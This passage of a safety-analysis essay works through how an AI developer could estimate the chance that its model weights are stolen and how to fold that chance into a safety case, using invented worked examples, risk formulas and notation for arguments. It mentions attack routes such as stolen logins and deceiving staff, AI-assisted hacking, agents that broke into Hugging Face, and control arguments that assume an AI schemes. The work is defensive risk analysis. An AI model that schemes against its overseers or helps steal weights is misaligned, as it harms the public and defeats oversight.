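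The table is too reassuring for other reasons as well. Each score is for one operation, but a state can try several times a year. RAND expects that some attack vectors are still unknown to security experts. The scores are more than two years old, and RAND marked seven vectors as liable to change very rapidly, including deceiving staff and all five AI-specific attacks.

The table is more useful for choosing which attack paths to examine. A path is a sequence of steps that ends with the weights outside the company, and the developer estimates the chance that each step succeeds against its own defences. Suppose a gang has a 50 per cent chance of stealing an engineer's login during the year, then a 40 per cent chance of reaching a server that holds the weights, and then a 10 per cent chance of getting 2 TB past the egress limit, the cap on how much data can leave the network. Multiplying these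 gives a 2 per cent chance of theft by this path during the year.

Each figure in that calculation has to be conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, because a gang that has got into the research network is probably more skilled than the average gang that tried.

Now suppose the developer finds ten paths, each with a 2 per cent chance. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

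$$1-(1-0.02)^{10}\approx 18\%$$

The paths are unlikely to be independent. All ten might end at the same egress limit, which either works or has a flaw. If the chance of a flaw is 10 per cent, and each path has a separate 20 per cent chance of getting as far as the limit, the result is

$$0.1\times\left(1-0.8^{10}\right)\approx 9\%$$

The total would be 2 per cent if all ten paths relied on exactly the same weaknesses, because they would succeed or fail together, and 20 per cent if no two could succeed in the same year. The figure that assumes independence is near the top of this range, so it looks cautious.

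But it is cautious only if the 2 per cent figures are right, and misjudging a shared defence can make them all wrong at once. If the egress limit in the example has a 50 per cent chance of a flaw instead of 10 per cent, the total rises from 9 per cent to 45 per cent. A developer should therefore put more effort into estimating the reliability of a shared defence than into finding an eleventh path. The list of paths will be incomplete anyway, because attackers learn from failed attempts and can join the start of one path to the end of another.

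### Counting past thefts

Suppose that five companies have each run closed, leading models for four years, and nobody knows of a theft from any of them. That makes 20 company-years. If every company has the same yearly theft probability *p* and every theft becomes known, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)²⁰. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

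$$p = 1-0.05^{1/20}\approx 14\%$$

The clean record is compatible with each company losing its weights about once every seven years. Establishing a bound of 1 per cent would take about 300 clean company-years. A developer that relies only on its own three clean years has a bound of 63 per cent.

If only some thefts become known, the developer has to divide the bound by the share that do. If half become known, the bound rises to 28 per cent. If only a tenth do, there is no bound, because even if every company lost its weights every year, there would be a 12 per cent chance that nobody heard of a theft in 20 company-years.

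For thefts by states, the share may well be that low. Many national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. Ladish (2024), a former member of Anthropic's security team, makes a similar point in the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, using leaked records of the US National Security Agency. Most of the agency's targets never appeared in public disclosures.

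Even ordinary incidents can take a long time to become public. A commenter on the forecasting site Mantic cites a 2023 breach of an internal OpenAI forum, which the public learned about only in 2024. Thefts by criminals are more likely to become known, because criminals often publish what they steal or demand money for it. If 80 per cent of their thefts become known, the bound for criminals is about 17 per cent, but the same 20 company-years give no useful bound on theft by states.

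Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to get a best guess rather than an upper bound. It adds one imaginary theft and one imaginary theft-free year to the record, which gives a probability of 1 in 22, or about 5 per cent a year. With so few data, the imaginary theft largely determines this estimate.

The count also depends on which events qualify. RAND knew of one clear case, LLaMA, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. In the second, an employee of an early-access customer put a model from the French company Mistral online in January 2024. Neither case involved a break-in, so a developer that never gives its weights to outsiders could reasonably leave them out, but one that gives copies to evaluators, customers or governments should count both.

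The older years in the record probably also make theft look less likely than it is now. A closed model from 2023 was a less tempting target than today's models, and fewer attackers had thought about stealing one.

### Comparing similar targets

Since few thefts of weights are known, the developer can look at other secrets that states and criminals wanted. A common example is the F-35, an American fighter aircraft. Ladish puts the cost of its intellectual property alone at more than $50 billion. China stole many of the plans and designs and built a similar-looking aircraft. The attackers broke into less secure companies working on the project and used that access to reach others.

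In some ways this is a good comparison for a leading AI model. The secret was extremely valuable, a capable state wanted it, and the owner had strong reasons to protect it. The weak point was the supply chain, and AI developers also depend on one. The forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a company's weight security is no better than its compute providers' security.

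The F-35 designs differ from model weights in ways that weaken the comparison. Engineers at many companies had to read and exchange the designs, and a thief could learn something from any one design. Most AI staff never need to read the weights, and a small fragment of the file is useless. The designs are more like the algorithmic insights that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe, so the F-35 theft is better evidence about the theft of training methods than about the theft of weights. But weights are a more attractive target, even if they are harder to take, because a thief with enough chips can use the model almost at once, while a state that steals aircraft designs needs years and a whole industry to make use of them.

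The theft of 22 million records from the US Office of Personnel Management, which Ladish also attributes to Chinese state hackers, may be a closer match for weight theft because it involved copying a large amount of data from one organisation. Ladish's best example of an OC3 attacker is Lapsus$, a loose group that Ladish describes, with slight exaggeration, as teenagers. In 2022 Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia and Microsoft and took source code from both, along with the usernames and passwords of 71,000 Nvidia employees. It got into Nvidia by deceiving people and needed no zero-days.

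People remember all these examples because the attackers succeeded, so the examples show that such thefts are possible but not how often attempts fail. To get a rate, the developer should list comparable targets before checking what happened to them. Suppose it lists 20 secret programmes that a leading state wanted to copy and finds that eight suffered a known theft within ten years. That is about 5 per cent a year for each programme. The true rate would be higher, because some thefts never become known.

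### Asking forecasters

Few forecasts of weight theft have been published, and most estimate something slightly different from what a safety case needs. The best known is part of AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario about how AI might develop, in which China steals the weights of the leading US project in 2027 because China is falling behind. A supplement, *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), predicts how well the leading US and Chinese companies will protect themselves over time. It uses RAND's security levels but rates weights and algorithmic secrets separately.

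A scenario can describe only one course of events, so one that includes a theft presents theft as plausible without indicating whether its probability is 30 per cent or 90 per cent. The prediction is also untested, because the year of the fictional theft has not begun yet.

Forecasting platforms do give probabilities. In 2022, Metaculus asked whether a leak or hack would make the weights of OPT-175B, a large language model that Meta was sharing with selected researchers, public before 2023 (*Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available*, 2022). The 57 forecasters put the chance at 1 per cent, and no leak occurred. This outcome is only weak evidence that 1 per cent was a better forecast than 10 per cent. About two months after the question closed, Meta's LLaMA leaked under a similar sharing arrangement. The 1 per cent estimate may have been right for the eight months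 the question covered, but it would have been badly misleading if applied to Meta's next model.

A more recent Metaculus question concerns the agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. In September, 14 forecasters gave a 7 per cent chance that somebody would confirm before 2027 that these agents had taken OpenAI model weights. No such confirmation had appeared by early December. The forecast covers only this incident, and the forecasters' chance of an actual theft could have been higher because a theft might go unconfirmed. Metaculus had only six forecasters in December 2024 on the broader question of whether any frontier lab's weights will be stolen or leaked before 2030.

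A developer also needs to convert a forecast about any lab into an estimate for itself. If forecasters gave a 30 per cent chance that at least one of six labs would have its weights stolen within three years, each lab's chance would be about 2 per cent per year, assuming the chances are equal and independent. A developer whose model is the most capable of the six should assume a higher chance than this.

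The developer can get more useful forecasts by asking its own panel about the exact quantity it has defined. Panel members should write down their figures and reasons separately before discussing them, so that the most senior person doesn't sway the others' answers. For attacks by states, the developer should keep the full range of answers. RAND's experts agreed much more closely about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5, so an average for the stronger attackers would hide the most important disagreement.

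### What makes theft more or less likely over time

According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic's report gives three reasons to expect weight security to get harder: the company's models are running in more places, attackers are becoming more skilled, and the reward for theft is growing. A company has little incentive to exaggerate such a problem in its own risk report, so the trend is believable, but the developer still has to work out how large the effect is.

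**More data centres.** Suppose the hypothetical developer's own site has a 1 per cent yearly chance of theft, and it adds four outside providers at 2 per cent each. The yearly chance of at least one theft rises to about 9 per cent, even though none of the sites has become less secure. The assumption of independence is closest to correct here, because different companies run the sites. But if they all use the same access software, one flaw could expose all five.

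**AI-assisted hacking.** Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) draws on cases from December 2025 to August 2026. It concludes that attackers can now carry out every stage of an operation faster, against more targets and with fewer resources, so the main danger goes beyond AI finding new software flaws. The tools are still improving, and Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as having the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any models it has released.

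As a rough estimate from RAND's table, if AI let a lone professional work as effectively as a crime syndicate, the number of attack vectors with a better than 60 per cent chance of success would rise from two to as many as 13. The real increase would be smaller, because some of the OC3 scores reflect what an insider could do, and a hacking tool does not provide insider access.

The distillation campaigns show how much rivals want these models. One of the three firms, MiniMax, ran over 13 million exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. Anthropic has since begun rewriting some of the model's visible reasoning, which makes the answers less useful for training. As distillation becomes harder, theft becomes relatively more attractive,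 but a company willing to open false accounts would not necessarily break into a data centre.

Outsiders cannot distill a model that has no outside users, so anyone who wants its abilities has to steal the weights or build something equivalent. One example is Anthropic's internal Model 2, and thezvi argues that its theft would be extremely bad. Keeping a model internal reduces the risk of misuse by customers but gives thieves more reason to target the weights.

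Some developments make theft less likely. Freely downloadable models that are only a few months behind make it less worthwhile. AI also helps defenders. Before releasing its strongest hacking model more widely, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, in which organisations with early access use the model to secure critical software. Defenders who find a flaw first can fix it for everyone, while an attacker has to keep it secret.

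This advantage disappears if companies are slow to install the fixes, because a published fix can show attackers where the flaw was. Finding flaws also doesn't help against several of the strongest OC3 vectors, including bribery, extortion, exposed credentials and deception of staff. AI-assisted defence is therefore a poor reason to lower the whole estimate in advance, though it justifies lowering the estimate for a particular path once the developer has closed the flaws on it.

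### Reporting the result

The developer should report a range for each class of attacker, with the evidence behind it and the date. For the most capable states, it helps to estimate separately the chance that a state tries to steal the weights and the chance that it succeeds. Ladish thinks advanced state actors can compromise almost any target but have to choose their targets carefully because each attack is expensive. If so, the probability of theft depends mainly on whether a state chooses this developer. If the chance of that is between 5 and 25 per cent a year, and a state that tried would succeed 80 per cent of the time, the annual probability of theft is 4 to 20 per cent.

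The hypothetical developer might publish the following table, which covers every item in the weight-security claim for the 12 months from 5 December 2026. The figures are again invented.

| Attacker | Chance of theft | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 and OC2 | Below 0.5% | Attack paths, which outside testers tried without success |
| OC3 outsiders | 1–5% | Attack paths; break-ins by groups such as Lapsus$ |
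| Own staff | 1–6% | Attack paths; number of people who could copy the weights |
| OC4 | 5–25% | Comparable espionage; expert panel |
| OC5 | 4–20% | Chance that a state chooses this target, times its chance of success |

The developer should explain what the ends of each range mean. For example, they could be the lowest and highest figures that anyone on the expert panel would defend.

Combining the rows into one figure would give roughly 11 to 47 per cent. A reader could not tell from this that most of the risk comes from states, which the developer doesn't claim to stop, or that better controls on staff would barely change the total. The top of the combined range is higher than the 28 per cent bound from the track record, but the two are compatible because that bound assumed that half of all thefts become known, and thefts by states probably become known far less often.

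The date matters because the estimate can become outdated before the safety case does. The developer should redo the estimate after adding a cloud provider, training a much more capable model or changing a defence that several paths share, and also if another company confirms a theft. One confirmed case in 20 company-years would raise the estimate from Laplace's rule from about 4.5 to 9 per cent a year.

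## Putting the theft probability into the risk estimate

In a safety case, the developer has to combine the chance of theft with an estimate of the harm that would follow to show how likely a catastrophe is. A 20 per cent chance of losing a harmless model matters less than a 1 per cent chance of losing a dangerous one.

### The formula

In any period, either somebody steals the weights or nobody does. The total risk is the average of the two cases, weighted by their probabilities:

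$$\text{total risk} = (1-p)\times\text{closed risk} + p\times\text{risk after theft}$$

Here *p* is the theft probability. The closed risk, which most of a safety case is about, is the chance of a catastrophe while nobody outside has the weights. The risk after theft is the chance of the same kind of catastrophe once somebody outside has a copy. The risk after theft includes misuse of the developer's own service, which continues after a theft.

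The risk after theft depends heavily on what the thief does with the file. If *q* is the chance that a thief sells, publishes or loses it, then

$$\text{risk after theft} = (1-q)\times\text{risk if only the thief has it} + q\times\text{risk if it spreads}$$

To estimate the risk if the weights spread, the developer can evaluate the model as if it were about to publish them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI did this for its gpt-oss models before releasing them. It compared them with three open-weight models from other developers and with a version of its closed o3 model trained to be helpful only. OpenAI adversarially fine-tuned its own models but not the other developers' models, so the comparison probably overstated what the release would add. An overestimate is the safer error for this purpose. A developer that has used the uplift model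 of Clymer and colleagues can also start from the figure it already has for novices without safeguards.

If only the thief has the weights, the risk depends on who the thief is. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating frontier AI, holds that the largest risks arise when a well-resourced actor such as a foreign state gets full access. Computing power is part of the reason. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a future in which models need far more computation for each answer. Running such a stolen model at the scale of today's leading services would cost the thief much more than the model originally cost to train. The cost would matter much less to a thief planning a single attack.

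### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. The hypothetical developer estimates the following for one year:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Closed risk | 0.01% |
| Risk if only the thief has the weights | 0.2% |
| Risk if the weights spread | 1% |
| Theft probability, *p* | 5% |
| Chance that stolen weights spread, *q* | 20% |

The risk after theft is 0.8 × 0.2% + 0.2 × 1% = 0.36%. The total is therefore

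$$0.95\times 0.01\% + 0.05\times 0.36\% = 0.0275\%$$

The theft term makes up about 65 per cent of this total, although the chance of theft is only one in twenty. Better safeguards on the service can do little to reduce that term, so even perfect ones would only bring the total down to about 0.018 per cent.

The two terms are equal when *p* is the closed risk divided by the sum of the closed risk and the risk after theft, which here is 0.01 / 0.37, or about 2.7 per cent. Above this break-even point, theft contributes more to the total risk than the controlled deployment does. Better safeguards lower the break-even point, so a developer with excellent classifiers can reach it even with quite good security.

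The example's 5 per cent theft probability is lower than the hypothetical developer's own estimate. The developer's table of attackers gave a combined probability of roughly 11 to 47 per cent, mostly because of state attackers. At that range, the total risk is 0.05 to 0.17 per cent, or five to 17 times the closed risk.

### The largest acceptable theft probability

A developer that has already decided how much risk it can tolerate can turn the formula round to find how much security it needs:

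$$p_{\max} = \frac{\text{tolerated risk} - \text{closed risk}}{\text{risk after theft} - \text{closed risk}}$$

If the hypothetical developer tolerates a risk of 0.02 per cent a year, *p* must stay below 0.01 / 0.35, or about 2.9 per cent, so the 5 per cent in the example is too high.

If the closed risk is already above the tolerated risk, no amount of weight security is enough. If the risk after theft is below the tolerated risk, the developer doesn't need weight security for this argument. A developer with a sound inability claim is in this second position.

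The acceptable theft probability is sensitive to the risk after theft. If that risk is 0.1 per cent, the developer could accept a theft probability of 11 per cent, but if it is 1 per cent, the developer could accept only 1 per cent.

A clean record can't show that *p* is below 2.9 per cent, because that would take about 100 company-years, five times as many as in the earlier example. The developer would have to rely on evidence about its own defences.

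The hypothetical developer probably can't get *p* that low if the total has to include theft by states. It could instead reduce the harm a thief could do. With *p* at 11 per cent, the total stays within 0.02 per cent only if the risk after theft is at most about 0.1 per cent, less than a third of the current estimate. Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data might achieve this, but better classifiers wouldn't.

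### Theft over several years

A 5 per cent annual chance of theft becomes about 14 per cent over three years (1 − 0.95³). The yearly risk from stolen copies also rises, because a copy stolen in the first year still exists in the third. For simplicity, the table assumes that any theft happens at the start of a year and that a stolen copy stays equally dangerous over time.

| Year | Chance that somebody has a stolen copy | Risk during the year |
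|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.028% |
| 2 | 10% | 0.044% |
| 3 | 14% | 0.060% |
| 4, after the developer retires the model and deletes its own copies | 14% | 0.050% |

The risk more than doubles by the third year even though the developer's security hasn't got worse. Retiring the model at that point removes only about a sixth of the remaining risk. A safety case that ends on the day the service closes leaves out the risk from the fourth year onward.

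### How long a stolen model keeps its lead

A stolen copy becomes less dangerous over time because open-weight models will eventually match it, so assuming that the danger stays constant is too pessimistic. How soon they match it depends on how far they lag behind closed models.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones on a general index of capability. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights became public on 4 November, matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days before. By this measure, someone who stole Fable 5.1 on its release day would have had a better model than any free download for 64 days. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had been released, and none yet matched the newer Fable 5.2. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 175 days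 behind at its release, but criminals can use open weights from any country.

Several flagship open-weight models released since 2024 were two to six months behind the frontier. *Open-weight models*, the research institute Epoch AI's list of its own findings, gives an average lag of around three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026.

These general figures probably understate the lag that matters for a safety case. Raschka points out that companies may have had private models at the same level months before release. A thief can steal those too. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open-weight models lag by four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions are not published.

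The larger problem is that a general score doesn't measure the dangerous capability. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before publishing the weights. Someone with a stolen copy of Fable 5.1 might therefore have kept a hacking advantage well after the 64 days ended.

The lag in hacking ability does seem to be longer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it matched the best closed models from four months earlier on short tasks, and got about as far in simulated network attacks as a closed model almost seven months older. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. CAISI, the institute's American counterpart, still rated GLM-5.2 significantly below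 the strongest closed US models.

AISI cautioned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump that closed models had made in April 2026. At least one has since come close. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, as Anthropic's Mythos Preview could when the company announced it five months earlier. They work at Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, but Barry estimated an even longer lag for the same model in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

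The lag changes the largest acceptable theft probability a great deal. If a stolen copy adds risk for only *L* years, the developer can multiply the bottom of the fraction by *L*:

$$p_{\max} = \frac{\text{tolerated risk} - \text{closed risk}}{(\text{risk after theft} - \text{closed risk})\times L}$$

The last column uses the invented risks from the worked example and assumes a theft on release day.

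| What the lag measures | Source | Lag | Largest acceptable *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability, Kimi K3.1 Pro at release | Raschka | 64 days | 16% |
| General capability, average in early 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months | 9% |
| Hacking, GLM-5.2 | AISI | 4–7 months | 5–9% |
| Hacking, GLM-5.3 | Barry | 6–7 months | 5–6% |
| Private benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 8–10 months | 3–4% |
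| No catching up within a year | – | 12 months | 2.9% |

The hypothetical developer's lowest estimate of 11 per cent is acceptable only in the first row, which is least related to any particular danger. None of the rows covers biology, the subject of the developer's safety case, and AISI warns against extrapolating its results to other capabilities. The developer should run its own biological tests on the best open-weight models. Until it does, it has no good reason to assume a lag of less than a year.

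Multiplying by *L* also assumes that a stolen copy does harm at a constant rate, which is doubtful. The copy is most dangerous while the thief is ahead of everyone else, which may last only a few months. For example, the defenders in Anthropic's Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a model comparable to Mythos Preview. A theft in the first weeks would have taken away much of that head start.

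### Marginal risk

When an open-weight model catches up with a stolen one, the marginal risk from the theft falls. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines marginal risk as the extent to which a release increases risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose, and the same idea applies to a theft. The danger to the public doesn't fall, and may well rise, because everyone now has the capability.

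Marginal risk is a sensible measure of what one developer's security achieves. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) states that releasing a model adds little risk if the model only repeats what people can already do cheaply with other tools. It adds that most current evaluations don't systematically compare models with those tools. A comparison at release isn't enough, because later fine-tuning can make a model more dangerous.

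Whether a model is within a risk limit can depend on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. Its review of developers' safety policies found that they are inconsistent about which baseline they use. Suppose that ten models are released in turn and each adds 0.02 per cent to the yearly risk. Each is within the hypothetical developer's limit of 0.02 per cent when compared with the model before it, but by the tenth, the total increase over the 2023 baseline is 0.2 per cent, ten times the limit.

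The baseline changes over time. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working exploits, at roughly $1,000 each. Stealing a closed model of the same ability would now add little to that danger, but would have been serious a year earlier. The developer should therefore state its baseline and the date, and use that baseline for the closed risk, the risk after theft and the tolerated risk.

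A developer's own security matters even if a competitor has an equally capable model and protects it badly, unless the competitor's model is almost certain to leak. If each company has an independent 5 per cent chance of theft, the chance that at least one loses its weights is 9.75 per cent. Perfect security at the first company would cut this to 5 per cent, so its own weakness adds 4.75 percentage points, almost as much as the 5 it would add if there were no competitor. Even if the competitor had a 50 per cent chance of theft, the first company would still add 2.5 points.

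This kind of reasoning also faces broader objections. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, an analysis of AI companies' policies, warns of a "boiling frog" effect, in which small increases in risk go unnoticed, and warns that a single defector could lead many others to lower their protections at once. The blog post *marginal risk is bs* argues that, with only three to ten frontier developers, one developer's marginal risk should naively be three to ten times smaller than the total. If the total risk is unacceptable, even a tenth of it may be too.

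### Inputs that affect one another

The values of *p*, *q* and the two risks are connected, even though the formula has a separate term for each. A developer that estimates each one separately can therefore get the total badly wrong.

The attackers best able to steal the weights are often also best able to do harm with them. When they are, a developer that multiplies the overall theft probability by the harm a typical thief would do will underestimate the risk. The developer can correct this by applying the formula to each class of attacker and adding up the results. The table does this with theft probabilities near the middle of the hypothetical developer's earlier ranges. The other figures are new and also invented. The risk if the weights spread is still 1 per cent.

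| Attacker | Theft probability | Risk if only the thief has the weights | Chance of spreading | Added to the total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC3 outsiders | 3% | 0.1% | 50% | 0.016% |
| Own staff | 3% | 0.05% | 40% | 0.013% |
| OC4 | 15% | 0.2% | 10% | 0.041% |
| OC5 | 12% | 0.3% | 5% | 0.039% |

Adding the closed risk of 0.01 per cent brings the total to about 0.12 per cent. (Summing the rows slightly overcounts cases in which two attackers both succeed.) States account for nearly three quarters of the added risk. But a theft by criminals is twice as bad as a theft by an OC4 group, because criminals want to sell a stolen model, while states want to keep it from their enemies. Cutting the chance of a criminal theft by one percentage point therefore helps twice as much as the same cut for an OC4 theft, and is probably easier. In a safety case about sabotage by states, an OC4 theft could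 well be worse than a criminal one.

Safeguards can also change the theft probability, because closing off misuse of the service makes theft more attractive. Suppose that better classifiers halve the closed risk in the original example, from 0.01 to 0.005 per cent. If *p* stays at 5 per cent, the total falls from 0.0275 to 0.0225 per cent. If the improvement pushes *p* above about 6.4 per cent, the total rises above its original level. This is a weak argument against classifiers, since most of the people they stop could never carry out a theft, but the developer should re-estimate *p* after improving its safeguards.

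A thief who reaches the research servers might also take several models at once, such as the released model, the version that refuses less and a late checkpoint of the next model. If the risk after losing all of them is 1 per cent instead of 0.36 per cent, the total in the original example rises from 0.0275 per cent to about 0.06 per cent. A safety case that counts only the loss of the released model would leave out more than half of that total. The next model's safety case might also omit this risk if it estimates theft only from the day that model goes on sale.

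Some effects of a theft don't fit into the formula. *AI Security Priorities* warns that theft could erase years of technological advantage and worsen the race between developers. An advantage of years is hard to reconcile with a lag of a few months, at least for models on public sale. But a developer that believes a rival has its model may well cut back on testing to get ahead again, and a resulting catastrophe would not involve the stolen copy.

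### Conditional risk and total risk

"The risk is low if the weights stay secure" is a statement about the closed risk. It can be true and well supported even if the weights are likely to be stolen. In the worked example, the closed risk is 0.01 per cent and the total risk is 0.0275 per cent. Only the closed risk is within the tolerated 0.02 per cent, so a developer that compared it, instead of the total, with the limit would approve a model it should hold back.

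Conditional claims, such as C2 in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, are a normal part of safety cases. Balesni and colleagues write their control arguments as the probability of an unacceptable outcome given that the AI will scheme, which omits the further condition that the weights are secure. Problems arise when someone summarises a safety case and leaves out its conditions.

Dividing the work between teams makes this more likely. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, leaves organisational security out of its report on safeguards, though the report describes early attempts to include the security of the surrounding infrastructure in estimates of the remaining risk. It is reasonable to cover security in a separate document, but someone still has to combine the two results.

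The developer should report both figures. People outside the company are exposed to the total risk, so that is the one to compare with the limit. The conditional figure is better for checking the safeguards, because uncertainty about theft can hide a change in them. If the closed risk doubled to 0.02 per cent, nobody would notice within a total that already ranged from 0.05 to 0.17. The hypothetical developer might write:

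> If nobody outside the company obtains the weights, we estimate a 0.01 per cent chance of a catastrophe over the next 12 months. Allowing for theft by any attacker, including states, we estimate 0.05 to 0.17 per cent. We would meet our limit of 0.02 per cent only if the chance of theft were below about 2.9 per cent, and we do not believe it is.

No company would want to publish that, and the developer still has a decision to make. But a reader who saw only the first sentence would reach the opposite conclusion about whether the model is safe to offer.

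### The objection from false precision

A sceptic can fairly say that these probabilities are made up, and that multiplying them gives an answer that looks more scientific than it is. In the worked example, halving the risk if only the thief has the weights (to 0.1 per cent) and the chance of spreading (to 10 per cent) lowers the total from 0.0275 to 0.019 per cent, which is within the limit. Nobody could say with confidence that the new inputs are worse than the old ones, and a developer that wants to release its model has a reason to prefer them.

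Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, but they think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. They also warn that very cautious estimates can end up "crying wolf". MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* gives a different reason for using numbers. MIRI, a research institute that expects advanced AI to end in disaster on the current path, wants companies to quantify their beliefs so that others can criticise those beliefs. It predicts that they would prove poorly justified. A company that disagrees could publish its figures to defend them.

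Many decisions depend only on whether *p* is above or below the largest acceptable value, so a rough estimate can be enough. The hypothetical developer's estimates vary widely, from 11 to 47 per cent, but all of them are above the 2.9 per cent limit, so the model fails. If they had ranged from 0.1 to 1 per cent, the model would have passed just as clearly.

The range can also straddle the limit, for example at 1 to 6 per cent. The calculation then can't show whether the risk is within the limit, and the developer should say so instead of picking a value in the middle. The developer can still work out which input would change the answer and try to measure it better. It would be harder to adjust the inputs until the model passes if the developer wrote down the limit and the ranges before doing the calculation and someone outside the company kept a copy.

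## Stating the dependency as an assumption or as an argued claim

Once the developer has estimated the chance of theft, it has to decide where the estimate belongs in the safety case. It has three options:

- **A declared assumption.** The author writes that the case relies on secure weights and doesn't argue for it.
- **A sub-claim.** The author claims inside the safety case that theft is unlikely enough, and supports this with evidence.
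- **A separate security case.** The security team writes its own structured argument that named files are protected against named attackers, and the author of the safety case cites its conclusion.

The wording can be nearly the same in all three, but a reader who doubts a sub-claim can ask to see the evidence for it. If the same point is stated as an assumption, the reader can only accept or reject everything that depends on it.

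### How the standard notations show each option

Safety engineers usually draw their arguments in one of two notations, of which Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is the more common. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a critique of AI safety cases by University of York researchers, cites evidence from 2014 that three quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case in GSN.

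In GSN, a claim is called a goal and is drawn as a rectangle. Solid-headed arrows lead down from it to the goals and evidence that support it. An assumption is drawn as an oval marked A, and the GSN community standard defines it as a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported. A hollow-headed arrow links it to a goal, showing that it is context for the goal rather than support for it.

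An assumption applies to the goal it is attached to and to everything below that goal, so its position matters. A theft of the weights would defeat the hypothetical developer's classifiers, its account bans and its ability to withdraw the model. If the developer attaches "the weights are secure" to its goal about classifiers, a reader will conclude that a theft would affect only the classifiers. The assumption should be attached to the lowest goal that has the claims about all three safeguards beneath it.

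In GSN, a sub-claim is an ordinary goal with its own support. A developer that plans to argue for the goal but hasn't yet can mark it as undeveloped with a small diamond underneath. This is more honest than calling it an assumption, because the diamond shows that the argument is still missing. If the support is in a separate security case, the developer can use an "away goal", which repeats the claim and names the document that supports it.

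The other notation is Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), which the British consultancy Adelard developed. An argument node explains why the evidence or lower claims are enough to establish the claim above. None of the three basic kinds of node is for assumptions, so authors tend to write them as claims with nothing underneath or mention them in the text of an argument node.

| Option | In GSN | In CAE |
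|---|---|---|
| Declared assumption | Oval marked A, beside the goal | Claim with nothing beneath it, or a remark in an argument node |
| Sub-claim | Goal with its own supporting goals and evidence | Claim with its own argument and evidence |
| Separate security case | Away goal that names the other document | Claim with the security case as its evidence |

Neither notation requires the author to record who is responsible for an assumption or when it expires, so a diagram can follow the notation correctly and still contain an assumption that is no longer true.

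### Safety and security cases in other industries

Other industries mostly keep safety cases and security cases separate. Carmakers follow the international standards ISO 26262 for functional safety and ISO/SAE 21434 for cybersecurity, and each requires its own case. ISO 26262 also requires the company to keep its safety and cybersecurity teams in contact. British nuclear operators write a safety case for each plant and a separate security plan, and the same regulator assesses both.

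Feakins and colleagues note that safety and security cases have historically been separate despite efforts to integrate them, and they cite earlier work that found significant differences between the two fields. One difference is that attackers change their methods when a defence stops them, whereas a failure rate measured on last year's bolts is a fair guide to next year's.

These precedents only partly support a separate security case. A nuclear operator whose computers are hacked still has the reactor and can shut it down, so most of its safety measures still matter after a security failure. An AI developer whose weights are stolen immediately loses most of its safeguards on the stolen copy. The security team therefore has to tell the safety team which copies and attackers the security case covers, for how long, and how likely theft is, as well as confirming that it has followed a standard.

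### Reasons to assume secure weights

The best reason to state weight security as an assumption is that arguing for it takes different expertise from the rest of the safety case. Someone who can judge whether a test of virology knowledge is realistic can rarely judge whether two computer networks are properly separated. A biologist who writes the security argument will probably write it badly, and the reviewers of the safety case may not notice.

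Another reason is that one set of controls protects all of the hypothetical developer's models. If each model's safety case contained its own argument about those controls, the arguments would soon become inconsistent.

Companies also have a reason for secrecy, since a detailed account of their defences would help a thief. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company listed ten security controls but redacted caveats on six of them, without indicating which six. An outside reader therefore has to treat all ten as possibly limited.

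But reuse and secrecy are reasons to write a separate security case. The developer can write one for all its models, show the full version to a few reviewers and publish a summary. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, already has a similar arrangement. Anthropic gives the unredacted text to an internal stress-testing team and will give it to some outside reviewers, who are also asked whether the redactions are appropriate. That check is worthwhile because in February Anthropic attributed a redaction in its description of two-person approval to public safety, but in April it attributed one in the same place to protecting intellectual property.

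### Reasons to argue for it

When a safety case states weight security as an assumption, usually no one is responsible for making sure it stays true. The safety team assumes it because security is someone else's job, and the security team may never learn that the safety case depends on its work. A security team that doesn't know this has no reason to tell anyone if it later lets a new cloud provider store the weights.

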